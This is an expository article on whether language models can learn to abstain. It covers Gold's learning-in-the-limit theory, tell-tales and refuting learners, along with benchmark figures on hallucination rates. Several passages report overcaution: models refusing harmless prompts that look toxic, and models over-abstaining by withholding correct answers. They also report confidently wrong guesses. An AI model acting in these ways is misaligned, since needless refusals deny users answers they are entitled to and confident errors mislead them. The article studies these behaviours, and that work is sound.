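# Learning with the option to abstain: identification in the limit and whether language models can be trained to say "I don't know"

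## Hallucination, abstention and the claim that models must err

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes how likely each token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary is to come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on large models of this kind, in which billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the probabilities.

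Developers set the parameters in two stages. In *pretraining*, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the words that actually come next. This produces a *base model*, which continues any text in the manner of its training data. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false at this stage. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the model is given only positive examples of fluent language and has to approximate the whole distribution from them. That works well for spelling and brackets, which follow patterns, but badly for arbitrary facts such as a pet's birthday.

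*Post-training* is everything developers do to the base model afterwards. They fine-tune it on example conversations and use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Post-training turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it also removes some of the falsehoods the base model learned from its training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Almost all attempts to teach a model to say "I don't know" take place during post-training or when the model is in use. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Know Your Limits* and found no research on abstention during pretraining.

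### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement given as a definite answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. These are *extrinsic* hallucinations, which conflict with the training data or the outside world. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. For example, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK".

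Not everybody uses the word this way, and the differences matter when interpreting theorems. In the mathematical framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala proposed in 2024, a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. *Innovation* (2026) states that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so a true sentence that no Wikipedia editor ever wrote would count. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, narrow the word to confident errors, which excludes a wrong guess openly offered as a guess. Their usage is close to the definition above, which also depends on the answer being definite.

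### Declining out of ignorance and declining to prevent harm

Abstention is an explicit "I don't know", or words to that effect, which a model gives because the answer is uncertain or unavailable. The research literature often uses the term more loosely. Wen and colleagues define it as any refusal to answer, whether because the query is ambiguous or nobody could know the answer, because the model lacks the knowledge, or because an answer might violate human values, for instance by putting someone's safety or privacy at risk.

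Refusing on grounds of harm differs from the other two because it is not evidence of where a model's knowledge ends. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may have all the chemistry in its parameters. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) cites benchmark results in which models that reliably refused toxic prompts also refused harmless prompts that looked toxic. Correcting that failure requires a better test for harm, since improving the model's estimate of its own knowledge would not help. A "refusal rate" that combines both kinds of refusal is therefore hard to interpret, so from here on "abstention" excludes refusals on grounds of harm.

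Some replies both decline and answer, such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be 1923." Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention, and anyone who counts hallucinations has to decide how to classify it.

### The claim of inevitability and OpenAI's reply

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, state the claim in its strongest form. They assume a function that gives every possible input exactly one correct output, and say that a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the function's on at least one input. They prove that for every computable model there is a computable function on which it hallucinates, and conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real models. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) restates the claim for a model that faces an open world, while *Hallucinations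 are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that hallucination is inevitable but argues that it need not matter much in practice.

In September 2025, OpenAI replied to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." In the accompanying paper, Kalai and colleagues support this with a toy program made up of a database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does well-formed sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. They argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, for which they prove a statistical lower bound on errors. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, said that post-training could in principle bring the rate down to zero. In *Evaluating large language models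 for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call hallucination an unintended outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Taken literally, the definition of Xu and colleagues counts "I don't know" as a hallucination wherever the function has some other output. Yet their discussion concedes that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They maintain that once it answers a question from outside its training data, that answer is wrong under some possible assignment of right answers. OpenAI's toy system avoids this because it answers only what its builders put in. The reply therefore refutes the word "inevitable", but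 the system is a database with a calculator attached, not a general assistant, so it doesn't show whether a model that takes questions on every subject can tell which ones to decline.

The remaining questions are what the theorems still prove impossible once a model may say "I don't know", and whether developers can train a model to abstain without making it useless.

The mathematics for the first question goes back to 1967, when E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees examples of a language but never hears which strings lie outside it. A model in pretraining is in nearly the same position. The second question is empirical, and the early evidence is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes current models as poor at abstaining across many kinds of unanswerable question and notes that fine-tuning can erode this ability. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that errs on 25%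 of questions and whose confidence scores are about as informative as those in published studies. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

### One hundred questions

We need several measures to tell whether abstention has helped, as a small example shows. Suppose 100 factual questions each have one right answer. Model A answers all of them, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Model B is the same model with the option to decline. It answers 70 questions, 55 correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines 30. A third model declines all 100.

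| | Model A | Model B | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 60 / 40 / 0 | 55 / 15 / 30 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Accuracy: right answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 55% | 0% |
| Coverage: definite answers ÷ all questions | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Selective error: wrong ÷ definite answers | 40% | 15/70 ≈ 21% | undefined |
| Conditional hallucination rate: wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 40/40 = 100% | 15/45 ≈ 33% | 0% |

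A has the higher accuracy, but the answers B gives are wrong about half as often as A's, which is what selective error measures. The last row shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. This measure comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions, where the denominator also includes partly correct answers.

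Published figures show the same pattern. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its selective error works out at 76%, compared with 54% for the newer model, and its conditional hallucination rate at 99%, compared with 33%.

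The conditional rate is 100% for any model that never declines and makes at least one mistake, even if it gets 99 questions right and 1 wrong. The rate can also differ widely between models with similar selective error. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 16% and a conditional rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and an accuracy of 39% and a conditional rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. If we ignore partly correct answers, those figures imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for Haiku and 49 for GPT-5, and a selective error of somewhat over half for both. Haiku gives fewer wrong answers because it answers fewer questions. Jackson and colleagues call their measure the "hallucination rate", but OpenAI uses the same phrase for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Model B would score 33% on Jackson and colleagues' measure and 15% on OpenAI's.

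Abstention can also lose correct answers. Model B declined 30 questions, of which A had answered 25 wrongly and 5 correctly. B avoided errors by declining the 25, but declining the other 5 was *over-abstention*, because it would have got them right. The over-conservativeness score in the survey by Wen and colleagues would count all 30 against B, because it counts every answerable question that a model declines. This seems too harsh, because a model is right to decline a question if it does not know the answer, even when the question has one.

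For the same reason, a high abstention rate does not by itself prove over-abstention. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities in a knowledge graph, warns that over-abstaining limits a model's usefulness, and cites as examples GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined between 49% and 56% of its questions. Those percentages don't show how many right answers the models held back, and to find that out one has to make them guess.

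Kalai and colleagues did so, in effect, when they ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA under two sets of instructions. Given only the question, it answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. When also told to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, and declined 1.5%. The second run therefore produced roughly 62 more answers per 100 questions, about 6 of them right and 56 wrong. These are net differences, since individual answers may have changed between runs. Declining had avoided a wrong answer about nine times out of ten, but it had also withheld about a quarter of the right answers the model could give, a much larger share than Model B's 5 out of 60.

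A model that always declines to answer makes no errors and has a conditional hallucination rate of 0%, but it is useless. A scoring rule can still rank it highly. The main index of *AA-Omniscience* subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for declining, so this model would score 0. Jackson and colleagues note that in November 2025 this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

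## Gold's model: identifying a language from examples

Gold had already described his 1967 model in a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum. He wanted, in part, to formalise how children acquire a language, on the view that they hear plenty of correct sentences but rarely learn which sentences are wrong. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls this view "now-contentious", but the mathematics does not depend on it.

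For Gold, a language is simply a set of strings, and a string is any finite sequence of symbols. The set could contain the grammatical sentences of English or, if we write numbers as strings, the even integers. Meaning plays no part. Learning is a game between a teacher and a learner:

1. Both know a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, which may be infinite.
2. The teacher secretly picks one of them, the target.
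3. The teacher shows the learner strings from the target, one at a time. The order is up to the teacher and repetition is allowed, but every string of the target must appear sooner or later. Gold called such a sequence a *text*, and later authors speak of *positive data*, because it never includes a string marked as lying outside the target.
4. After each string, the learner names one candidate. The teacher never tells it whether the guess is right.

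The learner *identifies the target in the limit* if it makes finitely many wrong guesses and then names the right language forever. A collection of languages is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every target in the collection and every order of presentation. The definition applies to collections because any single language is trivial to identify with a learner that always names it.

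Shafer's (2021) lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit*, give an example with sets of numbers. The teacher shows 6, and the learner guesses the set {6}. After 18, the learner guesses the multiples of 6, and it keeps that guess after 60. The next number, 14, is not a multiple of 6, so the learner switches to the even numbers, and it keeps that guess after 1002. If the target is the even numbers, the learner has been right since the fourth number, although the teacher has not told it so.

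The learner has unlimited time and memory, and it may make any finite number of mistakes. Gold proved that, even so, no learner can succeed on some very simple collections of languages.

### A collection that defeats every learner

No learner can identify every language in the collection made up of the finite sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive integers. An adversary playing the teacher can make any proposed learner fail on one of these languages, as follows.

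The adversary shows 1 repeatedly. This is positive data for {1}, so the learner must eventually guess {1}. When it does, the adversary switches to showing 2 repeatedly. The whole sequence is now positive data for {1, 2}, so the learner must eventually guess {1, 2}. When it does, the adversary moves on to 3.

If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, the adversary repeats the current number forever, and the learner fails on a finite set. Otherwise the adversary presents every positive integer in turn, so the sequence is positive data for the infinite set. But the learner guesses {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on without end, and all of these guesses are wrong, so it never settles on the right answer. The learner fails in both cases, which proves the theorem for this collection.

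Gold's own statement covers any collection that contains all the finite languages over some alphabet and at least one infinite language. This rules out identifying the class of regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, and every class that includes them. More computing power would not help, because the adversary's strategy works against any rule for turning data into guesses, including rules that no computer could carry out.

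### Angluin's tell-tale condition

A learner that always names the first candidate in the list containing every string seen so far can get stuck on a wrong one, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). The learner can discard a candidate that lacks some string of the target when that string appears, but positive data will never contradict a wrong candidate that contains the whole target. In the collection above, the infinite set must appear somewhere in the list, say in hundredth place. At most 99 of the finite sets can come before it, and the learner will never reach any of the others. Shafer calls this error over-generalisation.

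In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that a collection of languages is identifiable if and only if every language in it has a *tell-tale*. A tell-tale of a language L is a finite set of strings from L such that no other language in the collection that lies wholly inside L contains all of them. If the learner has to be a computer program, there must also be a procedure that lists the strings of a tell-tale for each language in the collection.

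In the example, the set {1, ..., n} has a tell-tale consisting of the single number n, since every candidate that contains n also contains all the numbers below it. The set of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member m and is therefore contained in the smaller candidate {1, ..., m}.

Without the infinite set, every remaining language has a tell-tale, and the learner can guess {1, ..., m}, where m is the largest number it has seen. If the target is {1, ..., n}, the guess is right from the moment n appears, and the learner changes its guess at most n − 1 times. Adding one language to an identifiable collection can therefore make it unidentifiable. The collection of all finite languages is identifiable, because the learner can guess the set of strings it has seen so far, so the size of a collection is not the obstacle either.

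Tell-tales are enough because the learner can name the first candidate in the list that contains all the data and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Suppose a wrong candidate comes before the target. If it lacks a string of the target, that string eventually appears and rules it out. Otherwise it contains the whole target and more, so its tell-tale must include a string outside the target. If it didn't, the target would be a smaller language containing that tell-tale, which the definition forbids. The teacher never shows the outside string, so the learner never names this candidate. Only finitely many candidates precede the target, so the learner eventually reaches the target and stays there.

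Tell-tales are also necessary. Shafer proves this with *locking sequences*, an idea from Lenore and Manuel Blum. If a learner identifies L, then some finite sequence of strings from L leads it to guess L, and no further strings from L change that guess. Otherwise, an adversary could present all of L while repeatedly inserting strings that change the guess. The strings in the locking sequence form a tell-tale. If a smaller candidate contained them all, the adversary could present the locking sequence, then continue with strings from only the smaller candidate, and the learner would keep guessing L.

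Allowing the learner more than one guess at each step weakens the result. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) prove that a learner with k guesses per step can succeed exactly when the collection splits into k collections that are each identifiable with a single guess. In our example, two guesses are enough: {1, ..., m} and the set of all positive integers. One of them is right from some point on, though the learner never finds out which. Some other collections can't be identified with any fixed number of guesses.

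### Labelled examples remove the obstacle

Gold also considered a teacher he called an *informant*, who goes through every possible string, in some order, and labels each as inside or outside the target. The strategy that failed on positive data, naming the first candidate that agrees with all the data so far, works with an informant. Any wrong candidate differs from the target on at least one string, and once the teacher labels that string, the learner can discard it for good. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the target, so the learner discards them all in finite time.

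This works for every collection that we can arrange in a list, provided that a program can decide whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. The strategy of the adversary from the proof fails here because, to pretend that the target is {1}, the adversary must eventually present the number 2 with the label "outside", and after that it cannot switch to {1, 2}. According to the abstract of Gold's paper in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, even the context-sensitive languages, a much richer class than the regular ones, are learnable from an informant.

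In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) apply both results to hallucination. They treat each language as the set of statements true in one possible world, and a language model as the set of statements it can output. A detector sees examples of true statements and has to decide, in the limit, whether the model can output anything false. They prove that this is possible exactly when the collection of possible worlds is identifiable.

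One half of the proof is straightforward, because a detector that can identify the target language can check the model's outputs against it. For the other half, we use a working detector to identify the target. We give it each candidate language as if that candidate were a model's output. The detector flags candidates that contain strings outside the target, including those that positive data cannot eliminate. The data eliminate the other incorrect candidates.

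However, their example of the difficulty is mistaken. They say no detector exists for the collection whose i-th language contains all the multiples of i. But the number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, so the collection is identifiable and, by their own theorem, has a detector. The learner only has to guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen.

A detector that is also given labelled falsehoods succeeds for every listed collection. It waits for a statement labelled "false" that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. The result explains why negative examples are useful, but Gold's informant eventually labels every string, whereas human raters label a tiny fraction of what a model could write and sometimes make mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector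 needs and what happens when the labels contain errors.

### What the theorem leaves open about language models

People drew broad conclusions from Gold's theorem long before chatbots existed. Johnson (2004) discusses an argument that children, who get no negative examples, must have an innate ability that stops them from settling on too large a language. The theorem is often taken as the precise mathematical form of this problem, but Johnson notes that views differ about what it shows. Conclusions about language models drawn from the theorem need the same caution.

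A learner can fail to identify a language without ever producing a false string. Consider again the learner that always guesses {1, ..., m}, and let the target be the set of all positive integers. Every guess is wrong because it is too small, but every number in it belongs to the target, so the learner can pick any of them without error. Guessing too large a set is riskier. If a learner guesses all the positive integers when the target is {1, ..., 5} and then picks a number from its guess, it may well produce 900. The theorem implies that some learners will get the boundary of the language wrong, but it does not determine whether their guesses will be too large or too small. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) contrasts the "largely negative" results for identification with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof that producing new valid strings is possible for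 every listed collection of infinite languages.

The theorem also concerns the worst case. The adversary in the proof waits for the learner to guess {1} before it shows a 2, and nobody arranges training text like that. A collection counts as unidentifiable even if each learner fails on only one target, for only one order of the examples. In our example, the learner that guesses {1, ..., m} identifies infinitely many targets and fails on only one.

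Replacing the adversary with random examples does not by itself solve the problem. Charikar and colleagues report results for strings drawn independently from a probability distribution over the target. If the collection is identifiable, some learner's chance of a wrong guess falls exponentially as examples accumulate. If it is not, no learner can guarantee that this chance falls to zero, however slowly. The learner knows nothing about the distribution, so when it has seen no number above 10 in a thousand draws, the target may be {1, ..., 10}, or all the positive integers under a distribution that makes larger numbers extremely rare.

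Knowing something about how often different examples occur would help the learner. Shafer gives the example of Alice, who eats lunch with Bob every day in a cafeteria that serves pasta, soup and salad. Bob has never ordered the salad, so she comes to expect that he won't. In Gold's model, it makes no difference whether Bob has ordered the pasta once or a million times. Like Alice, a child who says "goed" may learn from frequencies, dropping the word after noticing that "go" is common and "goed" is not, without anyone correcting the mistake.

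Language models rely heavily on this kind of evidence, since pretraining fits probabilities to text and doesn't require finding the exact boundary of a set. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* points out that they write new grammatical sentences after training on positive examples alone. This doesn't contradict Gold, because writing good sentences is a different task from identifying a grammar. It also doesn't show that language models can avoid factual errors, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays lack the patterns that make a missing verb form informative.

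### Success without confirmation

A learner that has identified the language cannot know that it has. Suppose the target is {1, 2, 3} and the learner has guessed it correctly for a million steps. The examples it has seen still don't rule out a 4 coming next.

The same happens with only two candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan take the set of all strings and the set of all strings of even length. A learner that guesses "even length" until it sees an odd-length string always ends up right. But no number of even-length examples can make it sure, because an adversary whose target is all strings can show any number of them before the first odd-length one. A learner that had to wait to answer until it was certain could name the set of all strings as soon as an odd-length string appeared, but it would never answer if the target was the even-length strings.

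## Learners that may withhold a guess

Gold's learner has to name a candidate after every string. Some later versions of the theory also let the learner output "?", meaning that it makes no guess for now. In *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* (2024), for example, the learner can either name a structure or output a question mark. This option is necessary if the learner is allowed no mistakes, but it doesn't help if the learner is allowed any finite number of them.

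### Finitely many mistakes

A learner that always outputs "?" is never wrong, so success must also require right guesses. A learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and infinitely many right ones, with any number of question marks in between. This task is exactly as hard as Gold's, even though the learner can abstain whenever the data are ambiguous.

To see why, take a learner that succeeds in this way and replace each "?" with its most recent guess, or with the first candidate in the list if it has not guessed yet. The new learner may repeat a wrong guess many times while the old one outputs "?", but only until the old learner guesses again, which it always does. Once the old learner has made its last wrong guess and then a right one, every output of the new learner is right. The new learner never uses "?", so the collection is identifiable in Gold's original sense.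 The collection containing {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive integers, is not identifiable in that sense, so no learner that may output "?" can succeed on it either.

In *Inductive Inference Machines That Can Refute Hypothesis Spaces*, Mukouchi and Arikawa (1993) define silence as an output of 0 and use a learner's most recent guess to judge whether it has settled. They also note that if any learner can identify a collection, then so can one that guesses after every string.

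The argument requires the guesses to settle on one index. A candidate's index is its position in the list, and the same language may appear at several positions. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) therefore defines identification so that, from some step on, each guess is right and has the same index as the one before. If a learner alternates forever between positions 3 and 8, and both hold the same language, filling in the question marks will not stop it alternating. *Learnability and Positive Equivalence Relations* (2020) calls learning *explanatory* if the guesses settle on one index, and *behaviourally correct* if they only have to be right from some point on. The distinction disappears when the learner can tell that two indices mean the same thing, because it can then keep the first. *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* uses this to turn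 one type of learner into the other.

### One guess, which must be right

In *finite identification*, the learner outputs "?" until it makes a single guess, which must be right. Here the option to abstain is useful. *Inductive Inference of Recursive Concepts* (Mukouchi, 1994) gives an example in which the candidates are the sets of multiples of each prime number. Suppose the teacher first shows 30. The target could be the multiples of 2, 3 or 5, so any guess might be wrong, and the learner outputs "?". If the next number is 14, only the multiples of 2 are left, and the learner can guess them safely. It never has to wait forever, because the teacher must eventually show the prime itself, which no other candidate contains.

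A collection of languages is finitely identifiable if and only if every language L in it has a *definite* tell-tale, a finite set of strings from L that no other language in the collection contains in full. This is stricter than Angluin's tell-tale, which only has to rule out languages in the collection that are proper subsets of L. Mukouchi credits the theorem to Lange and Zeugmann and to Kapur, as well as to his own earlier work.

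One direction of the proof uses a learner that waits until the data include a definite tell-tale of some candidate, then guesses that candidate. The guess is correct because no other candidate fits the data, and the wait is finite because the target's own definite tell-tale eventually appears. The other direction uses the strings that a successful learner has seen when it guesses L. If another candidate contained all of them, the teacher could have been presenting that candidate, and the learner would have made a wrong guess that it couldn't take back. So no other candidate contains them all, and they form a definite tell-tale of L. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) proves the same theorem with possible states of the world in place of languages and observations in place of strings.

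If the learner is a computer program, it also needs a procedure that prints a definite tell-tale for each candidate and then stops. For identification in the limit, the procedure need not stop or indicate when the tell-tale is complete. A learner with only one guess needs the procedure to stop because it cannot rely on a set that may be incomplete.

The single-element sets {1}, {2}, {3} and so on pass the test, because each is its own definite tell-tale and the learner can guess after the first example. The sets of exactly three numbers also pass, because the learner can wait until it has seen three different numbers. But the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on fail, even without the set of all positive integers. Every number in {1, ..., n} also belongs to {1, ..., n + 1}, so no examples from the smaller set can rule out the larger one.

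Mukouchi points out that finite identification is impossible if even one candidate lies inside another. So if the candidates are the sets of multiples of each whole number, they can be identified in the limit but not finitely, because the multiples of 4 lie inside the multiples of 2.

Avoiding such pairs is not enough. Take the set of even numbers and, for each n, the set made up of 2, 4, ..., 2n and the odd number 2n + 1. None of these sets contains another. Yet every finite group of even numbers is also contained in one of the other sets, so if the target is the even numbers, a learner that may never be wrong never guesses. A learner allowed one mistake can succeed by guessing the even numbers and, if an odd number appears, switching to the set that contains it.

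Mukouchi proves that allowing one more change of mind always makes more collections learnable. For example, the collection of {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} requires two changes in the worst case. Delaying a guess does not reduce this number, because the teacher can keep showing 1 until the learner guesses {1}, and only then show 2.

Labels can allow a learner to be certain. If an informant labels 5 as inside the target and 6 as outside, {1, ..., 5} is the only set of the form {1, ..., n} that fits, so these sets are finitely identifiable from labelled data. Adding the set of all positive integers makes the class no longer finitely identifiable, because any finite number of "inside" labels also fits some finite set in the class.

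Lange and Zeugmann proved that any collection of languages that is finitely identifiable with labels is identifiable in the limit without them. The labelled examples that single out a language L consist of a set T of strings in L and a set F of strings outside it. A candidate contained in L has no strings in F. If it also contains all of T, it fits every label, so it must be L itself. T is therefore an ordinary tell-tale of L.

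### When the target is not in the list

So far the target has always been one of the candidates. If it isn't, a learner can settle on a wrong guess that no example will contradict. Suppose each candidate is the set of multiples of some whole number, and the teacher presents all the numbers divisible by 12 or by 18. A learner that always guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far will guess the multiples of 6 once it has seen 12 and 18. It will never change this guess, although 6 and 30 are not in the target.

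A *reliable* learner never settles on a wrong guess. It identifies the target if the target is in the list, and otherwise it keeps changing its guess. Mukouchi credits Minicozzi and the Blums with introducing this idea for learning functions, and Sakurai with adapting it to languages. Sakurai found that the requirement is very restrictive with positive data, since a collection then has a reliable learner if and only if all its languages are finite.

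The proof reuses the adversary from Gold's theorem. Suppose a reliable learner could identify an infinite language L. As long as the adversary only repeats strings it has already shown, the data fit a finite set, so the learner cannot settle on L. The adversary shows the next string of L only when the learner's latest guess is something other than L or the learner has not yet guessed. It therefore presents all of L to a learner that never settles on L, which contradicts the assumption.

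If all the candidates are finite, a reliable learner checks whether the strings it has seen make up one of them exactly. If so, it names that candidate, and if not, it names a different candidate at each step. When the target is infinite, new strings keep appearing, so the learner never settles on a finite set.

Sakurai also studied a weaker requirement, which lets a learner settle on a wrong guess only if the guess contains the target and no smaller candidate inside the guess also contains the target. Every identifiable collection has a learner that meets this requirement. The learner that named the multiples of 6 behaved this way, since every smaller set of multiples leaves out 12 or 18. With labelled data, even full reliability is easy, because every wrong candidate eventually conflicts with some label.

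A reliable learner gives no explicit signal when the target is missing from its list, and an observer cannot tell whether it will ever stop changing its guess.

### Declaring that no candidate fits

Mukouchi and Arikawa were interested in machines that make scientific discoveries. Following Karl Popper, they argued that such a machine must be able to reject its whole space of hypotheses. Their *refuting* learner identifies the target if it is in that space. Otherwise, after a finite time, it declares that no hypothesis fits and stops.

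This declaration is final, so the learner may make it only when the data contradict every candidate. Any candidate that still fits could be the target. The restriction is serious with positive data. Suppose the candidates are all the sets of exactly three numbers, and the teacher shows 5 forever. The target {5} is not in the list, but the data always fit {5, 6, 7}, so the learner can never reject the list.

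Mukouchi and Arikawa prove that a collection has a refuting learner for positive data exactly when it meets three conditions. Every non-empty subset of a candidate must also be a candidate, there must be no infinite chain of larger and larger candidates, and a program must be able to decide whether a given finite set of strings fits any candidate. No collection that contains an infinite language meets all three. The collection of all sets of at most three numbers does, and its learner can reject the list as soon as it sees a fourth distinct number.

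The following table compares the four criteria on positive data.

| Candidates | Identifiable in the limit | Finitely identifiable | Reliable learner | Refuting learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, ... | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All sets of exactly three numbers | yes | yes | yes | no |
| All non-empty sets of at most three numbers | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ... | yes | no | yes | no |
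| The multiples of each prime | yes | yes | no | no |
| {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ... and all positive integers | no | no | no | no |

The second and third rows show that a collection can allow a learner to be certain which candidate is right without allowing it to be certain that none is right, or the reverse.

Labels help here too, since with an informant even the collection in the last row has a refuting learner, provided the target is not empty. If the target is not one of the candidates, some number lies outside it while the next number lies inside, and the learner can reject the whole list once it has seen both labels. But the collection of all finite sets has no refuting learner even with labels, because some finite set always agrees with the labels seen so far. Mukouchi and Arikawa's main result is that a learner with labelled data can refute large collections defined by a type of formal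 grammar if the number of rules is limited.

Later authors relaxed the definition. *Learning with Refutation* describes a version by Lange and Watson in which the learner has to reject the list only if some finite part of the data fits no candidate. A learner that sees only 5 would then not have to reject the sets of three numbers. *Refuting Learning Revisited* (Merkle and Stephan, 2001) studies "limit-refuting" learning, which lies between refuting and reliable learning.

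### Answering only where the candidates agree

People who use a chatbot want answers to particular questions, not the name of a language, so we can change the task to match. After the learner sees each string, someone asks whether some string x belongs to the target language, and the learner replies "yes", "no" or "don't know".

A candidate is *consistent* if it contains all the strings seen so far. If every consistent candidate contains x, the learner can safely say yes, and if none does, it can safely say no. If only some contain x, either answer would be wrong for some possible target, so a learner that must never be wrong has to say "don't know".

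We can apply this rule to the sets {1, ..., n} together with the set of all positive integers. Suppose the largest number shown so far is 5. The consistent candidates are {1, ..., 5}, every larger finite set, and the infinite set. They all contain 3, so the answer for 3 is yes, even if the teacher has never shown it. All of them except {1, ..., 5} contain 6, so the answer for 6 is "don't know". The answer is the same for every other number above 5, since some candidates contain it and others don't.

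If the target is {1, ..., 5}, no larger number ever appears, and the learner answers "don't know" about all larger numbers forever. It never answers "no". If the target is the infinite set, the learner eventually answers "yes" about any given number, but at each step it still answers "don't know" about infinitely many others. No learner can identify every target in this collection, yet the learner that answers questions never makes a mistake, although it can never tell where the target ends.

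With other collections the learner does better. In the example with the primes, after the teacher has shown 30, the learner can say yes to 60, which is a multiple of 2, 3 and 5, and no to 7, which is a multiple of none of them. It has to say "don't know" about 4, which is a multiple of 2 but not of 3 or 5. Once it has also seen 14, the only remaining candidate is the multiples of 2, and it can answer every question. In general, the learner no longer has to say "don't know" once the data contain a definite tell-tale of the target. This is guaranteed to happen for every target exactly when the collection is finitely identifiable.

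*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) applies a related idea when the teacher may leave out some strings of the target. While the data fit several candidates, the learner may name their intersection, the strings they all share. In an example with prime divisors, this learner succeeds where one that must name a single candidate fails.

The learner needs "don't know" here only because we forbid every mistake. If it may make finitely many mistakes on each question, it can say yes to the strings it has seen and no to all others. Its answer for a string in the target is then wrong only until the teacher shows that string, and its answer for a string outside the target is always right. This works for any language, without a list of candidates. But the learner only memorises the data, and if the target is infinite, at every point some of its answers are wrong.

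The same rule explains why any answer to a new question may be wrong in the setting Xu and colleagues study. They allow every computable assignment of right answers, so after any finite amount of training, the assignments that fit the training data still disagree about every new question. A learner that must never be wrong can therefore only repeat answers it has been given. To answer anything new without risk, it needs to know in advance that some assignments are impossible, and how much it can answer depends on how many it can exclude.

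The learner's assumptions also have to be true. Suppose it assumes that the target is one of the sets {1, ..., n}, but the teacher is presenting the odd numbers. After seeing 5, the learner wrongly says yes to 4, because all its consistent candidates contain 4. With positive data it will never discover the mistake, whereas an informant would expose it by labelling 4 as outside the target and 5 as inside. Even with the right list of candidates, a program may be unable to determine whether infinitely many of them agree, a difficulty that comes up again with undecidable questions.

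### Abstaining with labelled examples

Two models from machine learning measure how much labels reduce the number of "don't know" answers. Both assume that the labels are correct and that one of the learner's hypotheses is true.

In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener published *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Their learner receives a batch of randomly drawn labelled examples, then classifies new items drawn in the same way. It may decline to answer, but every answer it gives must be right. The best strategy is again to answer exactly where the hypotheses consistent with the examples agree, because any answer elsewhere would be wrong if a different consistent hypothesis were true. The remaining problem is to find the coverage, which is the proportion of new items the learner answers.

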